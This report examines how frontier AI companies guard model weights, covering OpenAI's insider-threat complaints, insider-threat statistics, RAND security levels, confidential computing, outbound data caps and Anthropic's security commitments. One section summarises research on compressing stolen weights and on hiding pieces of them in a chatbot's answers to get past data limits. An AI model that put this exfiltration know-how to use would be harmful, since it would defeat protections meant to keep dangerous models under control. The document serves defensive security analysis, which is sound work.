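Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery. In November 2026, Reuters described years of internal complaints about the company's security in a story that AsiaOne also ran as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

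Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Slack, a messaging service.

Many software companies use a monorepo because it helps engineers reuse each other's work and change many programs at once. OpenAI's was so large and tangled that a thief would once have needed weeks to find anything useful, which may have protected it. Reuters points out that AI agents can now search that much material. Similarly, according to a court filing, Alfozan allegedly used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

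Some of the staff who complained concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, publicly made the same point about AI company leaders in general, writing that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The five sources remain anonymous, and their claims about managers' priorities rest partly on impressions from meetings. But the complaint about the repository describes how the company stored its code, and OpenAI did not deny having a monorepo.

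OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the sources agreed. The company said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. Another person told Reuters that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure.

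The reply addresses the most serious interpretation of the complaints, since an employee browsing the monorepo would not come across the weights, but it doesn't address all of them. Code can show a thief how the company trains its models, and often what each machine stores and how programs log in to it. Moving a quarter of the production engineers also suggests that the company saw a lot of work to do.

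### How an insider threat programme works

An insider threat programme combines the vetting, access rules, monitoring and response that an organisation uses against harm by insiders. Delaney and colleagues group the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. A company has little control over its employees' motives, and it hires them for skills that would help them steal, so most of the programme has to focus on reducing their opportunities to do so.

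Companies vet people before giving them sensitive roles, confirming their identity, education and past jobs and looking for undisclosed ties or serious debts. This should stop a clumsy impostor, but it is much less effective against a state agent with a genuine identity and degree. Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent vetting will miss some foreign agents. Early vetting would not have stopped Ding either, because he had been at Google for three years before he took anything. Companies can repeat the checks later, require staff to declare outside work and follow up when a declaration looks wrong. These measures might have revealed that Ding was also chief executive of a competing start-up.

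Need-to-know access, which security specialists also call least-privilege access, means that people can reach only what their current task requires. In *Nextgov*, a publication about government technology, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers drew this lesson from the Alfozan case. An example shows how much it can help. Suppose that in any year one employee in 2,500 would steal the weights if able to, and that employees decide independently. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them is a thief is:

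1 − (1 − 1/2,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

With 50 people, the chance falls to about 2%. The rate of one in 2,500 is invented, but the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of people for any rate this low.

Insiders also have different levels of access. Delaney and colleagues want companies to count separately the people who can send questions to an unreleased model, those who can train it further and those who can access its weights. They include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might otherwise overlook. They also want a count of who can use "helpful-only" versions, which developers keep for testing without the usual safety filters. Someone with access to such a version could misuse a dangerous model without stealing anything.

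Some actions are risky enough that they should require two people's approval. Under this rule, an engineer who wants to move a copy of the weights makes a request, and a colleague has to check and approve it before the copy can be moved. Among the 50 people in the example, the chance that two or more are thieves is about one in 5,000. The real benefit is smaller than this suggests, because a recruiter could approach two people on the same team, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. The rule works best when approvals are rare, so that each one gets attention, and when the second person reports to a different manager.

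The rule must also cover administrators, the staff who run the systems and set everyone else's permissions, because an administrator who can switch off the approval step on their own can bypass it.

Logging records who opened which file, when and from what machine. A company has to keep these records on a separate system that the people being logged cannot edit, since an insider with enough access will otherwise delete the evidence, as xAI alleges Li tried to do. Logs rarely stop a theft, but they help investigators work out what happened afterwards. Google reconstructed months of Ding's uploads from his network history. OpenAI said it used its own models to understand the recorder and trace it to an employee.

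A company can also use the same records to detect a threat while there is still time to act. Software learns the normal activity of each person or team and raises an alarm when it changes, such as when a researcher downloads documents from a project they have never worked on. The company has to decide in advance which changes deserve an alarm. Alfozan allegedly began asking about executives' meeting rooms six weeks before the date prosecutors say he planted the recorder. Seen together after his arrest, the questions look like preparation, but at the time each could have come from an engineer trying to book a room.

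Departure checks focus on the period when people have the most reason to take things with them. The company removes the person's access, collects their devices and reviews what they copied over the previous few months, because someone who plans to steal will usually do so before giving notice. Contractors need the same checks, since they may leave one project for another without anyone telling the companies whose systems they could reach. In the Mythos case, a contractor's credentials were enough to get outsiders in.

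Delaney and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise manipulation and coercion, and giving anyone who thinks they are being targeted a confidential way to report it. This is one of the few measures that help with coerced insiders, who may want to be stopped. It will work only if employees who report a threat expect to be protected rather than suspected.

When an alarm or a report looks serious, the company must decide whether to cut off access at once, which protects the files but warns the suspect, or to watch a little longer and collect evidence. OpenAI chose to watch after finding the recorder. It put a camera in the conference room, and agents made an arrest nine days after the discovery. Waiting was reasonable once the company had the recorder. It would be a poor plan for weights, because a fast connection can transfer a terabyte in a few hours and nobody can retrieve the copy.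 For weights, the system should block the transfer before the company investigates.

Finally, the company has to find out whether these defenses work. Delaney and colleagues suggest hiring testers to act as insiders, including one backed by a foreign intelligence service. Each tester starts with an ordinary employee's access and tries to get the weights out. Few other tests would show whether employees read a colleague's request before approving it.

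### Why most alarms are false

Betrayal is rare, and this makes detection much harder than it sounds. Take a company with 5,000 employees, two of whom are stealing from it this year. Its detection software is very good: over the year it flags 90% of thieves and only 1% of honest employees. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
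| Honest | 50 | 4,948 | 4,998 |

The chance that a flagged employee is a thief is:

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%

About 29 of every 30 people flagged have done nothing wrong, because there are so many honest employees that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. A 1% error rate over a whole year is also optimistic. Software that wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand each working day would produce five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. Investigators who see that many will start closing cases without examining them carefully.

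A second, independent check makes it more likely that a suspect is guilty. Suppose an investigator reviews every flagged person, keeps 80% of the thieves under suspicion and clears 95% of the honest employees. That leaves 1.44 thieves and 2.5 honest people on average, so the chance that a remaining suspect is guilty rises to about 37%. But the company now misses 28% of thieves instead of 10%. Most of the remaining suspects are still innocent, which is a strong reason not to dismiss anybody because of an alarm alone.

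Limiting access reduces the number of false alarms, though not their share. If only 50 people can reach the weights and the software monitors only them, there will be about one false alarm every two years, few enough for a company to investigate each one properly and discreetly.

Better still is to watch for actions that have no innocent explanation. Employees copy text and open unfamiliar documents all day, so an alarm for Ding's kind of theft will always catch honest people too. Hardly anyone has a good reason to send a complete set of weights to an outside address. Suppose that an alarm for this catches the same 90% of thieves but goes off by mistake for only one honest employee in 100,000 a year. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

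1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.05) ≈ 97%

Weights are in this respect easier to protect from insiders than research ideas or business plans. A thief can still disguise the transfer, for example by splitting the files into small pieces, so companies also need technical limits that don't depend on judging anyone's intentions.

### Objections from the people who work there

Researchers rightly complain that such controls slow them down. If 30 people each wait an hour a day for approvals, the company loses the work of almost four full-time researchers, which managers will notice in such a close race. Supporters of stricter controls reply that most work doesn't need free access to the full weights, so a company can put heavy controls on them and light ones on everything else. This is a good argument for weights, but it is weaker for code and research notes, which people need to share to do their work. Splitting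 up a monorepo, for example, would slow every engineer down every day.

Monitoring also intrudes on people's lives. In the case against Alfozan, prosecutors rely on camera footage, his questions to a workplace tool and messages from an account they link to his wife. An employer watching 5,000 people, nearly all of them honest, lacks the evidence of a crime that gives criminal investigators good reason to look that widely. A company can reduce the intrusion by monitoring the systems that hold weights instead of people's general behaviour, telling staff what it records and deleting the records after a fixed time. Delaney and colleagues accept that employment and privacy law will limit even the statistics that companies give regulators about staff they have flagged.

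Suspicion may also fall on people because of where they come from. Prosecutors have accused a Chinese engineer of helping China and a Saudi engineer of having Saudi backing. In both cases judges found the evidence of work for a foreign government too weak, at least for the decision before them. Foreign governments do put pressure on their citizens abroad, particularly those with family at home, so nationality has some bearing on the risk, but it is a very poor way to pick out suspects. Suppose both thieves in the example belong to a group of 1,000 employees with the same nationality. The other 998 are honest, and a company that treats them all as suspects will lose some of its best researchers and get fewer reports of coercion. It would also miss people like Abouammo, who is an American citizen. American law generally forbids employers to treat staff differently because of their national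 origin. It is fairer to judge employees by what they do and by the specific pressures on them, and to offer help to those whom a foreign government might threaten.

These programmes can frighten whistleblowers, and of the objections to them, this one has the widest consequences for the public. In the logs, an employee who copies documents to show a regulator that the company is hiding a danger looks much like one who copies them for a competitor, and the company decides which of them to call disloyal. Bot Mutiny noted that in October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust", while the researchers denied wrongdoing. That dispute is unconnected to Alfozan's case, but employees who follow both may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

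Companies can lower this risk by letting staff take concerns to a regulator or an independent board member without their managers' knowledge, and by keeping investigators away from those reports. They can also treat the copying of weights more strictly than the copying of other material. Whistleblowers may well need emails, test results or meeting minutes, but almost none would need the weights, since a regulator can examine the model where it is. The tightest controls on copying weights would therefore hinder whistleblowers very little, whereas the same controls on every internal document could make it impossible for them to prove anything.

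## Which technical measures keep weights from being copied?

A technical limit on copying weights works the same way on a spy, a careless engineer and a hacker with a stolen password, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Fewer copies and fewer ways to reach them

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the worst-guarded one. Companies can also expose data by accident, as in a 2023 case RAND cites in which AI researchers at Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential material. From security level 3 (SL3) up, RAND calls for keeping only a few central copies, on machines used for nothing else, and for preventing employees from making extra copies on their own. This mainly defeats attackers who search for forgotten copies. It costs little money, but researchers who used to copy a model to a convenient machine must work on a shared one. RAND also suggests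 planting fake copies that set off an alarm when opened, though many experts doubt they work.

Companies can then restrict what people and programs do with the remaining copies. The copy-resistant software that SL3 requires takes a request and returns only a result, such as the model's answer to a question. Researchers who train the model further get separate functions that return only the signals they need for training. The security team has to check how someone might abuse each function. Even a function that returns only one chosen weight per call could let a thief rebuild the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

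For research that needs more freedom, RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on a server that releases very little data, or work in a closed room on computers with no outside connection. At most 100 people could use the server, 50 could use the room, and 20 could copy the weights. Some experts RAND consulted said the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

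Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, which breaks these rules. Such study matters for safety, and a company that enforced the rules strictly might understand its own models less well until it had rebuilt those tools.

### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles the files so that only someone with the right key can read them. It is cheap enough that RAND expects it even at SL1. It protects against stolen disks and tapped cables, but not against a thief who gets the key. Experts told RAND about "break glass" access, an emergency permission that can open everything, including all the encryption keys. Administrators and legal departments may have this access, and some of those people know little about security. At SL5, RAND allows no spare way to recover a key, so a company that loses one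 permanently loses access to the data it unlocked.

Encryption also has a gap, because a chip must decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. Before anyone sends it the weights, the chip produces a cryptographic proof of its identity and the code it is running. With the right design, a hacker who takes over the server or a dishonest administrator at a cloud provider sees only encrypted data.

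RAND requires confidential computing at SL4 where it is available. The key must never leave the protected area, and only code that the company has checked and signed may run there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, although in mid-2024 they considered it not ready for everyday use on AI chips.

Several chip makers and cloud providers now offer confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists what still holds companies back from using it. Managing keys for thousands of chips is complicated, chips from different makers have no common form of proof, and staff find it hard to investigate a fault or break-in when they can't look inside the protected area. The paper also calls for better measurements of how much confidential computing slows a model down.

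Physical attacks are a bigger weakness of confidential computing, which for now offers much more protection against a remote hacker than against a spy who can open the machine. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), makers of commercial AI chips don't promise protection against someone who tampers with the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory separate and check their code. An attacker might also get data out by combining several operations that are each permitted.

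### Isolated networks and trusted parts

An isolated network has no outside connection, so a remote attacker has no direct path to the weights. States have still found ways across, and RAND cites a survey of 15 years of their attempts. RAND also notes that computers give off faint radio signals and sounds that can reveal what they are processing. SL5 therefore adds shielding, frequent inspections and strict rules on what people may carry out of the room.

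Isolating a network is inconvenient. Staff have to travel to the machines, and someone must check every piece of software before it goes in. At SL5, an engineer couldn't plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault. An isolated network also can't serve customers.

Isolation also fails if the equipment or software is compromised before it arrives. In December 2022, attackers tampered with a component of PyTorch, software that many AI developers use. At SL3, RAND asks companies to buy hardware from suppliers with a good security record. At SL4, it asks them to audit the code built into every device, and it names network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps. RAND also says popular AI software probably wouldn't pass a strict review, because it relies on so many other programs. A company would have to secure all of those or write its own replacement. These checks matter most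 against states, which have the patience and reach to corrupt a supplier.

### What an outbound data limit can do

An outbound data limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. Take a model with half a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, which makes one terabyte, and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day:

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 100 days

If the thief first compresses the files to a sixteenth of their size, only 62.5 gigabytes have to leave:

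62.5 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day ≈ 6 days

The cap slows a theft, so it is useful only if somebody notices before the copying is finished. It works against every class of attacker, provided the attacker can't change it. RAND therefore wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, for example a cable that physically can't carry data any faster, even if an intruder has taken over every computer inside the network.

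RAND's suggested caps are much tighter than 10 gigabytes a day. For the same one-terabyte model, they work out as follows:

| Level | Cap | Time to copy the full files | Time after sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, for staff who run their own code | 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 6 years |
| SL4, all connections together | 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 15 months |
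| SL5, everything leaving the isolated network | 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 5 weeks |

The SL5 cap is less loose than it looks for a model of this size, because it includes disks and documents that people carry out, and several people must approve each one. RAND also foresaw part of the compression problem. It advised companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief might keep only four bits of each weight or take only part of the model.

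Some of RAND's experts considered these limits on outgoing data extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Text takes up very little space, so a slow link can still carry a model's answers, which favours the supporters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a group of chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The group could still answer questions in text but couldn't usefully join other groups to train a large model. They think companies could build this with small changes to existing technology. They propose it as a way to verify treaties, but the slow link would also delay anyone trying to copy the weights.

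### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies compress their models to run them more cheaply, usually by a factor of up to four, and the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can compress the weights further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) tests how much difference this makes.

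The experiments used two small open models from the Qwen2 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model was compressed to several sizes, and the compressed versions were trained further and tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The comparison method was AQLM, one of the best existing methods for compressing models that have to run efficiently.

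| Model | Bits per weight | Score, compressed and repaired | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% | 34.0% |

Cutting the smaller model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 lowered its score by only 1.6 points. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. Repairing the compressed model took one billion tokens of text, compared with seven trillion for the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights.

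The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at a little over tenfold compression. It also got far less repair, only 50 million tokens, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The paper's higher estimates, of a hundredfold and more, rest on weaker evidence. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, the team measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test how well the model still worked. By that measure, larger models were easier to compress. If this holds for frontier models, which are many times larger, thieves could compress weights further than these experiments suggest. Nobody has shown that it does.

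Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take. They imagined an attacker who has already broken into the servers of a popular chatbot and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers to 200,000 accounts. The model has 1.8 trillion weights, which fill 3.6 terabytes. The attacker compresses them 32-fold, more than the team achieved without a clear loss of quality. With these assumptions, the paper's formula gives the following times:

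| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The service's output matters even more than compression. Adding one image a day makes the theft about fifty times faster, because the attacker can hide far more data in the traffic. The paper sensibly suggests keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the systems that send finished images and speech to users, so that the link between them needs to carry only the language model's own output.

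Even for text, a single cap on the whole service wouldn't help much. If 100 million people each receive ten pages a day, as the paper assumes, about three terabytes leave the company daily, nearly the size of the weights. The cap has to be set for each machine or small group of machines, whose share of the traffic is tiny.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on how closely the company watches. The team assumed that the company has a 0.1% chance each day of noticing the theft. At that rate, even an uncompressed transfer, which takes four months, would succeed 89% of the time. If the daily chance were 1%, the uncompressed theft would succeed only 31% of the time and the compressed one 96%. The calculation leaves out some things that would help the defender. For example, a busier attacker is easier to spot, and the company might also notice the computing work of compressing the files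 on its own machines.

### Three ways to make stolen weights harder to use

The same team tested three defences that change the weights. One was to train a small model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this increased the difficulty by only 3–10%. If the compressed file were 10% larger as a result, the six-day transfer in the earlier example would take about 15 hours longer.

Another defence is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers. A thief who copies the files slowly ends up with pieces from different versions, which don't fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can convert the pieces back to a common form. They got a converted layer working again after only a few dozen training steps. Rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder, so the defence may still hinder a thief, but a company couldn't rely on it.

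The team had the most success with forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that record where and when a copy was made. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the team could still read it perfectly after training the model further. But that training used only 1.2 million tokens, about 800 times fewer than the team needed to repair its compressed model, and the test didn't include any deliberate attempt to remove the mark.

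A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it could help a company find the server that leaked the weights and take the thief to court. This works only if the company can get hold of the stolen weights, which is plausible when someone has posted them online and unlikely when a foreign government is running them in secret.

### Secure weight modules

Some organisations already keep their most valuable secrets in hardware that never reveals them. The authorities that vouch for the identity of websites, for example, store their keys in devices called hardware security modules. The device signs a document with the key and returns the signature, but nobody can read the key. In 2024, RAND proposed something similar for AI models, and Gekker and colleagues developed the idea into a secure weight module (SWM).

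An SWM would be a sealed, tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and does all the calculations with them. It would take in questions and return answers, but the hardware would have no operation for reading the weights. Ordinary confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system or other general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit. Its simpler design might allow engineers to prove mathematically that it can't leak the weights by certain routes. It would be designed to defend against the most capable states, including spies with physical access to the device.

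No SWM exists yet. Existing security modules contain fairly simple chips, but an SWM would need something close to a full AI processor inside its sealed box. According to the paper, the complete device is several years from production, and estimates for the tamper resistance alone range from 18 months to four years. The paper's target is a slowdown of less than 10%. The experts behind the paper ranked confidential computing fourth and SWMs eighth among their most important priorities. Neither made their list of the ten most cost-effective, which included cheaper work such as security standards and incident response plans.

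Even a perfect SWM would not stop distillation, because an imitating model can learn a little from every useful answer the original gives. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail released with each answer and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider distillation an unsolved problem. An SWM might not protect the weights during training either. RAND expects that developers may have to train a model on an isolated network and load it into the modules there.

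### What the upper security levels require

The higher security levels combine most of these measures, along with guards and a larger security staff. The main additions in RAND's scheme are:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems with a few closely defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof modules |
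| Hardware | Suppliers with a good security record | Audited devices and confidential computing | Mathematical proof that key parts work correctly; only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Building | Locked or guarded at all times, with regular searches for intruders and hidden devices | Guards and electronic systems on every route in; no phones nearby | Several armed guards, nobody working alone, and frequent inspections of every device |
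| Security team | At least two dozen people, or 5% of all staff if that is more | About 100 people | At least the SL4 team |

SL3 mostly requires discipline, since a company could meet nearly all of it with products already on sale. SL4 begins to change how the company works. Edits to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can review them, and the security team can veto even commercially important product decisions. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet SL4.

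SL5 also depends on equipment and buildings that don't exist yet. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier companies, is trying to work out what a company must start on now. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from this group. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Chips take years to design, so companies have to tell chipmakers what they need long before they buy. The secure buildings also take years to plan and build. The draft bases them on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with no windows or wireless devices.

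The draft proposes two zones to limit the damage to research. The inner zone, called the "weight enclave", holds the weights and runs only code that has passed testing. A larger zone around it, also cut off from the internet, lets researchers and AI systems try out new code quickly. Each enclave must fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. That could rule out training a single model across several sites, and the draft leaves open whether long-distance links can be made safe enough to avoid this.

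### Could a company reach SL5 alone?

Most published work on SL5 assumes that governments will have to help. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that companies could reach SL4 without coordinating with the state, but not SL5. States have things companies can't buy, such as classified information about attackers, secret methods for protecting hardware, and the legal power to investigate job applicants thoroughly. They can also test defences realistically. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial team can fully imitate the most capable states, so a company working alone might never find out whether its SL5 defences worked.

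In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the American government and companies jointly build highly secure data centres, which the government would own. He expects this to cost tens of billions of dollars and suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. He argues that companies won't spend enough on their own, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on others and because any company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

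State help would also bring problems. Thiergart warned that government security clearances are too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreign researchers. Dividing staff into small groups that can't share information, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She suggested offsetting some of the disadvantage by rewarding companies that reach a high security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

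Official standards are at an earlier stage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, noted that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first draft of guidance on securing them. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations. These should help companies fix ordinary weaknesses, but they fall far short of SL5.

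SL5 is hardest to reconcile with selling AI. Thiergart said in 2025 that it was unclear whether a company could keep answering users' questions at all under it. The Task Force mostly avoids the problem in its draft by concentrating on companies whose AI systems do their own research, where it expects a model to be worth more inside the company than on sale. A company could then secure its best model for internal use and sell weaker ones, but it would give up a lot of revenue and be tempted to release the best model as soon as a competitor did.

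Nevo's answer to the race is to develop the tools now and use them only when a model becomes important enough to national security. He says this wouldn't in itself slow AI progress. That is largely true of research into better chips and buildings, which other people can do while the companies carry on, but less true once a company has to move its models and staff into the new system. Waiting is also risky, because if a company takes six months to switch on SL5 after discovering that a model is dangerous, a state has those six months to steal the weights from the old system.

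## How well do the leading companies protect their weights today?

Anthropic says it cannot yet protect its weights from governments that use newly discovered flaws, and that no other frontier developer can either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises the risk report in which the company said this. Companies probably protect their weights much better against criminals, rivals and ordinary employees, but nearly everything the public knows about that protection comes from the companies themselves.

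Much of that information is in their safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies explain which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what safeguards and security they will apply when they find them. Anthropic has published enough about weight security to show what a company promises in such a policy and what it leaves out.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's safety levels do not correspond to RAND's security levels, despite the similar names.

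The ASL-3 standard applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These include filters on what the public model will answer. Stolen weights would come without those filters, so the standard also requires protection against theft.

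In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company set itself the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It divided the attackers as follows:

| Attackers Anthropic aims to stop | Attackers it excludes |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
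| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
| State programmes that attack many targets with known methods | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees with no access to systems that handle weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic calls the excluded employees in the last row "sophisticated insiders", which is easy to misread because the term refers to their access, not their skill. An engineer who can ask for an hour's access to the weights counts as one, even if they know nothing about espionage. The standard therefore excludes the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

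On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and described the change as a minor revision. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). Whatever the reason, the change made the standard considerably easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, since the company activated ASL-3 the same month.

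A company may still have defences against attackers it excludes from its security claims. Anthropic requires anyone who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls should hinder a dishonest engineer, though Anthropic doesn't claim they would be enough to stop one.

The approval rule was one of more than 100 new controls. Anthropic also began limiting outbound data, allowing only approved software to run on employees' devices, and requiring extra reviews for changes to sensitive code. It called the outbound limits preliminary and hoped to eventually make them tight enough that an undetected theft would be very difficult. Outside auditors had examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic's remaining tasks included "resolving and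 reducing exceptions and bypasses", so some people or systems could still avoid some of the rules.

### The cloud provider problem

Anthropic serves its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop their own AI models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the computers that hold them. Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at the companies that host its weights. The post argues that Anthropic is unlikely to be able to stop those teams, and is therefore probably breaking its own policy.

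Much depends on how one classifies cloud provider employees who can touch the machines but have no permission to read what is on them. If the standard covers these people, Anthropic has to show that physical access wouldn't get them the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but these would do little to stop a theft if a partner's own managers ordered it.

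Confidential computing would make such a theft harder. But in February 2026, Anthropic's list of possible projects still included a study of whether it could adopt confidential computing throughout its research, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's former safety targets.

### Two reasons for excluding states

Anthropic's explanation for leaving out state attackers has changed. The 2025 standard excluded them because Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A government with its own weapons scientists, for example, would gain little from a model that helps beginners. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, instead says that defending against state attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

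The 2025 reason applies only while a model has nothing to offer a state, and that seems to have changed within weeks of the February report. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April, partly because it had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In August it still excluded state attackers from the scope of ASL-3, though by then only the second reason could have justified this.

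### What the February 2026 revision changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, it had committed itself to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for weight security, as the July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes clear:

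| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
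| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research and close monitoring of internal work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest level of access |

For the two more dangerous kinds of model, Anthropic recommends a level of security that it doesn't promise to reach. It explains that if a company paused to improve its safeguards, less careful competitors could take the lead, leaving the world less safe.

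This argument partly holds for theft. If two companies have equally dangerous models, a thief will target the one with weaker security, so strong security at the other won't help much. But the argument doesn't hold for a company whose model is clearly the best, because a thief can't steal an equally good one elsewhere. Anthropic partly allows for this. It promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

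The revision also dropped the old lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". Security teams need to be able to replace outdated measures without rewriting a policy each time, but outsiders could check the company against a fixed list much more easily than they can against the phrase "highly protected".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

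### Targets for 2027

Anthropic has replaced some firm commitments with a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. It does not regard the goals as binding, but it promises to report openly on whether it meets them. As of October 19, 2026, it aimed to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It had just added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

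According to the same roadmap, AI systems that could fully automate the work of large research teams are plausible "as soon as early 2027". Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for its main security goal could fall several months after such a system exists.

Anthropic has also been exploring isolated networks. In May 2026, it doubted that they were feasible within the next one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose, and begun using some of the necessary controls. It gave less attention to physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, which is more than it expected in May but far from isolating all its weights.

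### What a list of controls leaves out

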